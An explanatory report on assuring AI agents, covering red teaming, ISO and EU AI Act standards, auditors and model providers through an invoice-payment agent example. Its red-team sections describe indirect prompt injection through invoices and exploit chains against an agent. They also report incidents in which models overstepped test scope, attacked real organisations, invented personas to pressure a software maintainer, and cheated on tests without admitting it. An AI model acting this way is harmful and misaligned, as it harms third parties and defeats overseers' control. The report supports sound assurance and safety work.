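# Who can assure an AI agent: the work of red teams, standards bodies, independent auditors and model providers

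## What has to be assured in an AI agent, and who takes part

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, with limited human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Assurance means producing evidence and judgments that justify relying on such a system or refusing to. Red teams, standards bodies, independent auditors and the companies that train AI models all do some of this work. How much each can do depends on what an agent consists of and who controls its parts.

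The definition above is one of several. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports no consensus on a definition and instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Being an agent is also a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) takes four measures from earlier research: how loosely the goal is specified, how directly the system affects the world, how goal-directed it is and how far ahead it plans. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval in between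 rates high on all four, while a program that scores applications for a human decider rates low.

Suppose a manufacturer runs an agent of the first sort and also lets it pay invoices. A software firm built this purchasing agent on a language model that another company, the model provider, trained and hosts. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the purchase order and the goods receipt in the manufacturer's accounting system, compares the three, and releases the payment if they agree. It must wait for a clerk to approve any payment above €10,000. IMDA calls this level of human involvement "agent operates, human approves" and gives payments above a preset amount as an example.

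### How an agent differs from a model that answers

A model asked on its own whether it would pay an invoice that matches no order will very likely answer no, but that is weak evidence of what the purchasing agent would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) identifies four differences. First, a test question is short and draws attention to what matters, while an agent takes in a stream of emails and records in which nothing may flag the one relevant fact, such as a new bank account number. Second, an answer is only text, but surrounding software turns an agent's output into actions, and steps that each look harmless can add up to a harmful sequence. Third, an agent gets results back and acts on them, so early mistakes can feed later ones. Fourth, the software prompts the model to plan and supplies it with memory, so the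 agent's state depends on what has happened to it so far.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests when testers put the models inside an agent. In another experiment, standard training on human preferences corrected a misaligned model's behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call the evidence preliminary, and it predates the newest models, so the size of the gap between chat and agentic behaviour today is unknown.

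A software firm can greatly change what an agent is able to do without changing the model. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the organisation ARC Prize, show this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model under two versions of the surrounding software. At the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the plain version, in which it kept only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 98.6% with a version that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model. These are puzzle scores and have no direct bearing on safety.

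Assurance therefore has to cover the whole assembly. IMDA lists its parts as the model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, the protocols that connect tools and agents, controls (access limits, automatic filters, human approvals) and logging. Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold or harness. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) explains that the model proposes or selects an action, and the harness sets the conditions under which that proposal changes anything outside. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, both of which follow from the design. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends mainly on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to proceed, which depends mainly on its instructions and on human involvement. The purchasing agent is a bookkeeping aid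 if it has read-only access to the ledger, but the same model with nearly the same instructions can empty an account if it also has permission to pay.

The controls are also the part outsiders can learn least about. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers, manuals and policy documents on agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed tool use and 37 clearly showed monitoring, but only 6 made clear where a checkpoint sat, 4 made clear whether the checker was independent, and 2 made clear how anyone would recover from a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo chose the sample for its detail. Because they counted only what was in public documentation, companies may well have controls that it does not describe.

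### What can change after a test

Any of these parts can change after testing. The provider may update the model, the software firm may reword an instruction, and the manufacturer may raise the payment limit or connect a second bank account. The agent's memory may fill up, or a supplier may redesign its invoices. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, warn of "silent degradation", in which an agent gets worse long after release, although no user has modified it, because something it depends on has changed.

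A change of surroundings alone can affect how well an agent performs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is only an anecdote, but it gives a manufacturer reason not to assume that good test results from somebody else's office will hold in its own.

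*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can misbehave even when its model, configuration, credentials, tools and outside conditions all stay the same. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and a finite test leaves out most of the situations the agent will eventually face.

### Assurance and its seven tasks

An evaluator can ask whether a model's output is correct, but according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the evaluator of an agent must ask whether the system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. That requires a much more exact statement of what is being claimed. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, lists what such a statement needs: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the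 version and the treatment of uncertainty. It also calls for tests of the assembled system along the path that real data will take, before deployment and before any material change.

The last item on that list is easy to skip. Suppose an agent processes 3,000 test invoices without making a wrongful payment. A standard statistical bound, three divided by the number of trials, then puts the true rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A manufacturer that handles 50,000 invoices a year could still average up to 50 wrongful payments a year. The bound also holds only while next year's invoices resemble the test set, and a forger's invoices will not.

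Testing is therefore only part of assurance. UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" the trustworthiness of AI systems, and adds that developers, deployers and third parties can all do it. For agents the work divides into seven tasks:

1. Setting criteria produces written requirements for judging the agent, such as "no payment without a matching order".
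2. Searching for unknown failures produces examples of bad behaviour for which nobody had thought to write a test.
3. Testing against criteria produces results that show whether a particular version meets a particular requirement, and how often it fails.
4. Verifying claims and records produces a finding on whether a company's statements about its agent are true and whether the records behind them are complete and unaltered.
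5. Watching operation produces a running account of what the agent receives and does after release, with warnings when something looks wrong.
6. Intervening produces a change in events: someone holds a payment, revokes a credential or shuts the agent down.
7. Deciding on reliance produces a decision with a name under it, to use the agent, to use it only for small sums, or to leave it alone.

In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government body, sorted assurance differently, into two families. Compliance assurance, which includes audit and certification, compares a system with an existing standard. Risk assurance, which includes red teaming, is an open-ended examination of how a system works and what could go wrong. CDEI considered independent third parties essential to compliance assurance, but thought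 risk assurance may benefit from outside expertise without strictly requiring independence. It also complained that people used "audit" loosely for both, and they still do.

### The parties

A red team is a group of people or tools that attacks a system, with permission, to find failures. It may belong to the company that owns the system or come from outside. A standards body publishes agreed requirements or test methods; the international bodies ISO and IEC are the best known. Accreditation, a related activity, is formal confirmation that a body is competent and impartial enough to certify others. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants it. An independent auditor is an outside party that checks claims or practices against stated criteria and signs an opinion. The model provider is the company that trains the underlying model and usually runs it as a service, as OpenAI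 and Anthropic do.

Two more companies are involved after the model provider. The agent builder, which is the software firm in the invoice case, combines a model with instructions, tools and permissions to make an agent. The deployer, here the manufacturer, uses the agent in its own operations. One company can hold more than one of these roles. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinctions, and its "system provider" is roughly the builder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that most scaffolds are outside the control of the company that trained the model.

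Governments take part as testers as well as lawmakers. Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and evaluates the security of agents. NIST (2026) said that responses to its request for evidence from deployers, developers and security researchers would inform voluntary guidelines.

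If the provider runs the model as a service and the software firm runs the rest, control over the purchasing agent and visibility into it are divided roughly as follows.

| Part | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider trains and updates it; the software firm picks a version | The provider; the other two see a version name, documentation and behaviour |
| Instructions | The software firm writes them; the manufacturer adds house rules | The software firm; the provider, since the text travels with each request; the manufacturer often sees only its own rules |
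| Tools | The software firm writes the connectors; the manufacturer and its bank run the systems behind them | The software firm; the provider sees the model's calls and the replies sent back to it; the manufacturer and the bank see what their systems then did |
| Permissions and payment limit | The manufacturer sets them; the software firm's code enforces them | The manufacturer and the software firm; the provider can at most infer them |
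| Memory | The software firm stores it | The software firm; the provider sees whatever portion goes to the model |
| Surroundings: suppliers, orders, goods | The manufacturer and its suppliers | The manufacturer, in part; the other two see only what reaches the agent |
| Logs | Each company keeps its own | Each company sees its own, unless a contract opens them |

The right-hand column shows what is technically visible, but a contract may forbid the provider to keep or read the requests. None of the three companies can see the items in every row. The table omits red teams, standards bodies, auditors and government institutes because they can see none of these items until one of the three companies, or a law, gives them access.

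The later argument about providers uses a distinction between assessors and evidence sources. An assessor issues a judgment that others rely on, while an evidence source holds or produces records that an assessor needs. The manufacturer's bank is an evidence source because its statements show where the money went, but nobody would rely on it to judge whether the agent is safe to use.

### Five properties that fix what a party can do

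Assurance firms told the UK government that they often lack access, meaning the ability to examine a system and its records. Their clients may guard commercial secrets, put delivery first or be unaware of the risks in their own systems, and some fear that sharing too much would weaken their security. A contract or statute can solve most of these problems.

Independence means having no interests or relationships that would bias one's judgment. Ghanem and Al-Bander would establish it by tracing who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, and they treat how much an auditor can see separately. An engineer at the software firm may be able to read every log, but more access would not make her independent, because her salary depends on sales of the agent.

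Authority is the power to obtain records or stop something. Under the AI Act, public authorities can demand documents, enter premises and have a system withdrawn. Private checkers usually have much less authority. Shi and DiFranzo describe a validator that can inspect the final state of a task but cannot halt the deployment.

Continuous presence means being connected to the agent while it works. An auditor who visits once a year can reconstruct the past year's payments but cannot prevent them. A checkpoint that appears after the payment "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo put it, so it cannot prevent the payment either.

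Local knowledge is familiarity with the particular business in which the agent acts. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that providers have more technical expertise, but argue that providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent design, tools and environment. They argue that builders and deployers are better placed to understand these risks. For example, an invoice for twice the usual quantity of steel might be fraudulent, or the factory might have added a night shift, and the purchasing clerk is most likely to know which.

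## Red teams: finding failures by attack

A purchasing clerk can recognise an odd order but is unlikely to imagine an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to pay a different account. A red team tries such attacks before a criminal does. Of the seven assurance tasks, its main one is to search for unknown failures.

### From an agreed threat to a retest

The team and the agent's owner first agree on who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and what the attacker can access. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, assume an attacker with one chance to plant text in a document, email or web page that the agent will read later. This attacker cannot change the user's request or step in once the agent has started. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. For the purchasing agent, an invoice is the obvious place to plant the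 text. The two sides also write down which systems the team may attack, which it must leave alone and under what conditions it must stop.

What a red team can find also depends on its access. A team that can only send in invoices and watch for payments will learn that an attack worked, but perhaps not why. If it can also read the agent's instructions, tool definitions and logs, it can choose its attacks better. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 exercise in which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. Early access helped CAISI understand the product's architecture before it attacked the released version.

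The team then builds a test environment. For the purchasing agent, this could be a copy of the accounting system with invented suppliers, plus a payment connector that records each transfer without moving money. The copy has to be realistic enough for the agent to behave as it would in real use. It also has to be isolated from real systems, because an agent under attack may take harmful actions. This risk is much lower when testers only ask a model for text.

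Different parts of an agent call for different methods. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, divides the work by layer. A program checks servers and other known software against a list of known weaknesses. An AI model reads the code of the agent's tools and looks for flaws that no fixed rule describes. Weaknesses in the agent's behaviour appear only when somebody interacts with it while it runs. To test the model itself, testers send it many disguised harmful requests and count how often it complies.

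Once the environment is ready, the team can test single steps. It can check whether the agent treats text inside an invoice as an instruction, or whether the payment tool accepts an account that belongs to no known supplier. Then it tries chains of steps. CAISI found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using them. Its testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and got past those protections in about half of their attempts. A skilled attacker could have used this method to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

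Chains are also the main reason why testing actions differs from testing text. A tester of text can score each answer on its own. Zhu and Yang describe an agent's run as a trajectory, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …), where each o is something the agent observes and each a is what it does next. They also write out the series of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's aim and measure how far along it the agent gets. Suppose a forged invoice leads the purchasing agent to look up the criminal's account and prepare a transfer of €12,000, which stops because a clerk must approve it. A test that looks only at the outcome would record a failed attack, even though the trajectory shows that a transfer of €9,000 would probably have gone through.

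Zhu and Yang's attack program uses this measure of progress to improve its next attempt. In a simulated workplace-chat system, it succeeded in 77.1% of cases, compared with 58.3% for the best rival automatic method. They warn that a weak model may look safe only because it cannot complete the attacker's task, so a useful report also gives the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks.

The team repeats a successful attack from the same starting point and records how often it works. It also reads the logs to check that it has interpreted the result correctly. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test to complete a task, and reports that every model attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so an agent's own account of a run is poor evidence.

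The report then goes to whoever can repair the agent. Yang and colleagues' program lists each weakness with its type, severity, evidence and a suggested remedy. After the repair, the team reruns the original attack and variations on it, since a filter that blocks one exact wording may miss others. The team should also rerun ordinary invoices, because an agent that refuses every payment would pass the security test.

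### What a result proves

One reproducible failure proves that the tested version of the agent has a weakness under the tested conditions. It does not show how often that weakness will matter in ordinary use, but it is enough to justify repairing the agent or refusing to rely on it.

Finding no failures proves much less. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the rule from the invoice example, three divided by the number of trials, gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.00994. An agent that makes 10,000 runs a day could still fail about 100 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the team would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

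The same arithmetic gives a more useful result when a team's attacks succeed. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence.

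Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore does not show that these models can break into any well-defended company. It also gives an idea of what large samples cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $5 million.

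Even a bound based on 30,000 runs does not hold against an attacker who adapts. Someone who repeats an attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. A competent attacker will also change the attack after each refusal. Zhu and Yang's results show how much this can matter, since the better attack program raised the success rate by almost 19 percentage points. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for defeating the safeguards of even the best-defended systems, so attackers may not need much human labour to persist.

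The bound also stops holding when the model is updated. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but anyone who had concluded from this that an agent could not break into such a network would have been wrong as soon as the agent's builder switched to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

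### Outside testers depend on the provider

The manufacturer can attack its own purchasing agent with the access it already has. Providers usually run classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous activity, around their models, so a test with the classifiers on measures the model and the filters together. Only the provider can arrange for an outside team to test what the model would do without them. AISI gets this access as a trusted partner of the providers.

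In July 2026, AISI used the arrangement to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes the design. Seven models made 122 runs with the developers' cyber classifiers off. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks to attack and some systems to leave alone, according to OpenAI (2026), but they did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet.

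In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

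These proportions are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse, and later agents found and used what it left. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Bad behaviour in one run could therefore make bad behaviour in the next more likely, so the formula for independent runs does not apply. AISI also found that some prompts had misled the agent into thinking the task could not be solved within the rules. It cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

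AISI also simulated the internet for its test of GPT-6 Astra, which it reported in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, with its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

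AISI names simulation awareness as the main limit on these results, since the model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. The results are also limited for deployers because AISI tested the model without the filters that OpenAI puts around it for customers. The 29.2% is evidence about the model's tendencies, but AISI would have to run the same test with the filters on to estimate what customers will see.

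This kind of access may now become harder to get. After the July incident, OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Both steps are reasonable after tests that reached real people, but they also give each company more say over who may test its models rigorously. A red team cannot change that on its own, though a law or a firmly worded contract could.

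### Tests that reached real companies

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, but in other cases testers believed that no connection existed. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Each model was supposed to find secret information hidden in a fictional network. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did.

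In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded the company was real. Most of the techniques were basic, such as trying weak passwords. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

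Anthropic at first saw the cases as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) withdrew that view. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also reran the research model from its recording. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. A single run in which an agent behaves well is therefore weak evidence, even when the good behaviour looks deliberate.

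The later assessment also shows that a clean record can mean little. Anthropic's pre-release audits of these models had not revealed misconduct this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the rules. Its first search of the records also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic has since rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a test. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

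Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, had built the test environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also broke into outside organisations during tests with Irregular. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular traced the Meta case to the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed. The news site CyberScoop quotes Irregular as saying it had made internet access available "unintentionally".

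Irregular left the connection open, but it was not the only party that could have prevented the break-ins. Anthropic wrote the false statement about internet access into the prompt, set no limits on where the model could search, and ran the models without their usual safeguards. It blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and accepts that either could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs during the runs. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It is most sensible to hold each company responsible for what it controlled: Irregular for the network, Anthropic for the prompt and the missing safeguards, and both for not testing whether the environment was isolated. A contract can fix this by naming the person who must confirm, before the first run, that the environment has no outside connection.

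### Where a red team's work stops

Even with better contracts, a red team would not monitor an agent's daily use, because its engagement ends while the agent keeps working. Its findings can still be useful afterwards. Zhu and Yang used the trajectories of their successful attacks to build a guard that checks an agent's tool calls as it works. In their tests, the guard cut the attacks' success rate to nearly zero without disrupting legitimate tasks. But someone with a continuous connection to the agent has to run such a guard and respond to its alarms. AISI was not monitoring its own July test this way. Its general security monitoring detected the traffic only after the fact, and AISI has since begun to build monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

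A red team also cannot certify an agent by attacking it. Certifiers attest that a system meets a known requirement, and any two competent certifiers should reach the same verdict. Red teams often report different findings, even when they are equally competent, because each chooses its attacks according to its own skill, time and access. A report of no failures therefore reflects the search as much as the agent.

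A red team can report that the purchasing agent paid two forged invoices in 1,000, but it has no authority to decide whether that is acceptable or to hold other companies to the same limit. Parliament could give a government tester that authority, but it would then be acting as a regulator. After the summer's break-ins, AISI published lessons for other evaluators, and Irregular began a white paper on containing such tests. Other evaluators can ignore both and leave their internet connections open.

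## Standards bodies: setting criteria and deciding who may certify

A manufacturer can decide how many wrongful payments by its AI agent are too many. A standards body can set a limit for a whole industry, but more often it tells companies to set their own and keep to it. Accreditation determines who may judge whether companies keep to the limit.

### From a proposal to a certificate

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. It writes its AI standards with IEC, which covers electrical technology. A new standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. The members of the committee for that field vote on it, and several must agree to send experts. The experts, many of whom work for companies that the standard will affect, write a draft and revise it in response to comments. The national bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the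 committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. After publication, ISO asks its members at least every five years whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard.

ISO treats a text as having consensus when no important interest group keeps opposing it on a matter of substance, even if agreement is not unanimous. Rival companies and governments can therefore accept the same text, but requirements that nobody finds intolerable are more likely to pass. For example, a rule that every company must define an acceptance criterion for its tests will pass more easily than a rule that an agent may make at most one wrongful payment in 100,000.

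ISO writes standards and leaves certification to other organizations. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the standard for AI management systems. The software firm that built the purchasing agent adopts the standard's requirements and hires a certification body, usually a private company, to check that it meets them. The certification body first reads the firm's documents and then checks whether staff work as the documents describe. If they do, it issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a smaller audit. An accreditation body, such as UKAS, checks the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work.

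Certifiers already had general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO added requirements specific to AI management systems in ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025). According to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, these cover auditors' skills, independence and confidentiality, and give a basis for accrediting British certifiers. BSI saw a need for them because qualified auditors were scarce and AI developers themselves sold many of the assurance services available in Britain. However, ISO/IEC 42006 has no rule for a certifier whose own AI tools run on the same model as its client's product.

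### Why a certified firm can sell an unreliable agent

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation must have a policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certificate shows that the organisation does these things.

Suppose the software firm tests the purchasing agent and finds that it pays two forged invoices in 1,000. The firm enters the result in its risk register, and a manager accepts the risk because most customers require a clerk's approval above €10,000. The firm may well pass its audit because it has assessed the risk, recorded it and made somebody responsible for the decision, even though the agent will still pay some forged invoices. The same certificate can cover ten of the firm's agents, including some that the firm releases after the auditor's visit. The certifier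 also has no reason to check the manufacturer's supplier list or payment limit, because they belong to another organisation.

ISO 42001 certification is better evidence of orderly management than of a commitment to ethical and trustworthy AI, although Tamura's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* presents it as a signal that an organisation prioritises the latter. Evidence of orderly management still has some value to the manufacturer, because if the agent pays a forged invoice, a certified firm should be able to say who accepted the risk and which tests they relied on.

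A product standard would come closer to what the manufacturer wants to know. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) looked for one to build on. ISO/IEC 25010 lists nine quality characteristics of software, including safety, and ISO/IEC 25059 adds others for AI, such as whether a user can control the system and step in. Neither sets levels or a procedure for assessing them. ISO/IEC 33020 sets levels, but it rates an organisation's processes, not a particular release of its software.

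Certifying a product also requires a repeatable test method. For an agent, the method would have to specify the test environment, the attacks, the number of runs and what counts as a failure. Naik and colleagues at the Indian company Algen.AI tried to write a method for assessing released versions of agents. It covers 40 capabilities, such as whether something stops a run that would otherwise never end, and awards up to seven "stripes". AI judges rate the evidence, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level.

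Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. The rules allow no more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs. For 12 of the 30, the judges had not seen the files they needed to reach a level. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, but when the researchers changed the evidence, only 11 of 22 did. A certifier could not rely on a method whose results depend so much on which files the judges see. The researchers revised the rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels, so the trial mainly shows how hard such a method is to write.

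### Criteria for agents

Some criteria for AI suppliers already exist outside ISO. The Cloud Security Alliance, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of controls in 18 domains, with separate instructions for different kinds of supplier. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released on 22 June, describe what an auditor should ask of a company that trains models. The company should undergo an independent assessment at least once a year, covering its training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. Its policies should also specify which changes to a model trigger another audit.

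One control in the catalogue, AIS-11, concerns agents. The auditor finds out whether the model can plan and call tools, examines built-in safeguards such as refusals and output filters, and checks the documentation of the model's limits.

The Cloud Security Alliance's companion guidance, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), limits each assessment to the components, processes and data for which the supplier being assessed is responsible. One assessor would therefore examine the model behind the purchasing agent, and another would examine the software firm's code. Both could be satisfied even if the model and code fail when combined. For example, the code might correctly block an unapproved payment of €12,000, and the model might then send two payments of €6,000. The division is sensible because a supplier cannot open another company's systems to an assessor,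 but somebody still has to test the assembled agent.

So far, other bodies offer certifiers less. The engineers' association IEEE has two projects on agents, P3709 and P3777. The P means that a project is not yet a standard, so nobody can certify an agent against either. NIST plans voluntary guidelines on agent security. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework has no direct path to certification. NIST's profile on AI and cybersecurity, released as a draft in 2025, is also guidance.

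### Standards under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives some standards legal weight. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance another way.

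Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it falls under certain EU product laws or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Paying a manufacturer's invoices is not on the list, so the purchasing agent would normally fall outside these duties. But under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its supplier excludes high-risk uses in all of its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

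Conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on sale. In seven of the eight areas, the company that supplies the system does this check itself. It confirms that its quality management and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration. In the eighth area, biometrics, the company may do the check itself only if it has fully applied the listed standards. Otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, must examine the system. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

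Employment is one of the seven areas, so an agent that ranks job applicants can reach the market without any outsider having examined it. In those areas the quality of the standard matters a great deal, because the standard may be the only part of the process that the supplier does not control. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's involvement in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

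The Act divides logging and monitoring between two companies. The system's provider, which is the agent builder in the invoice case, must design the system to record events automatically, collect data on how it performs after sale, and report serious incidents. The deployer must monitor the system in operation and appoint competent people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the builder. Each company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties don't cover the model provider's own records of each request, so the builder needs a contract to see them.

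These roles can change. If the manufacturer starts using the purchasing agent to rank job applicants, it would count as the provider of a high-risk system under a 2026 amendment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. The software firm would then have to give the manufacturer documentation, tell it about known failure modes and allow targeted access for testing, unless the firm had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. One sentence in the documentation could therefore leave the manufacturer with all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out.

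Companies that train the most capable models have separate duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The code calls for tests of the model with tools and scaffolding attached, for independent outside evaluators, and for monitoring after release.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the standards. Agents also make these standards harder to write. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires "accuracy", which presupposes a right answer. There is one when an agent checks whether an invoice matches its order, but there is no single correct decision when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance.

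### AIUC-1

A private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has moved faster, launching a framework called AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser reports that it is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is a report on a service company's general controls that many American business customers request from software suppliers. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains, including security, reliability and accountability. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* describes it as a certification of a specific AI system or product, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide.

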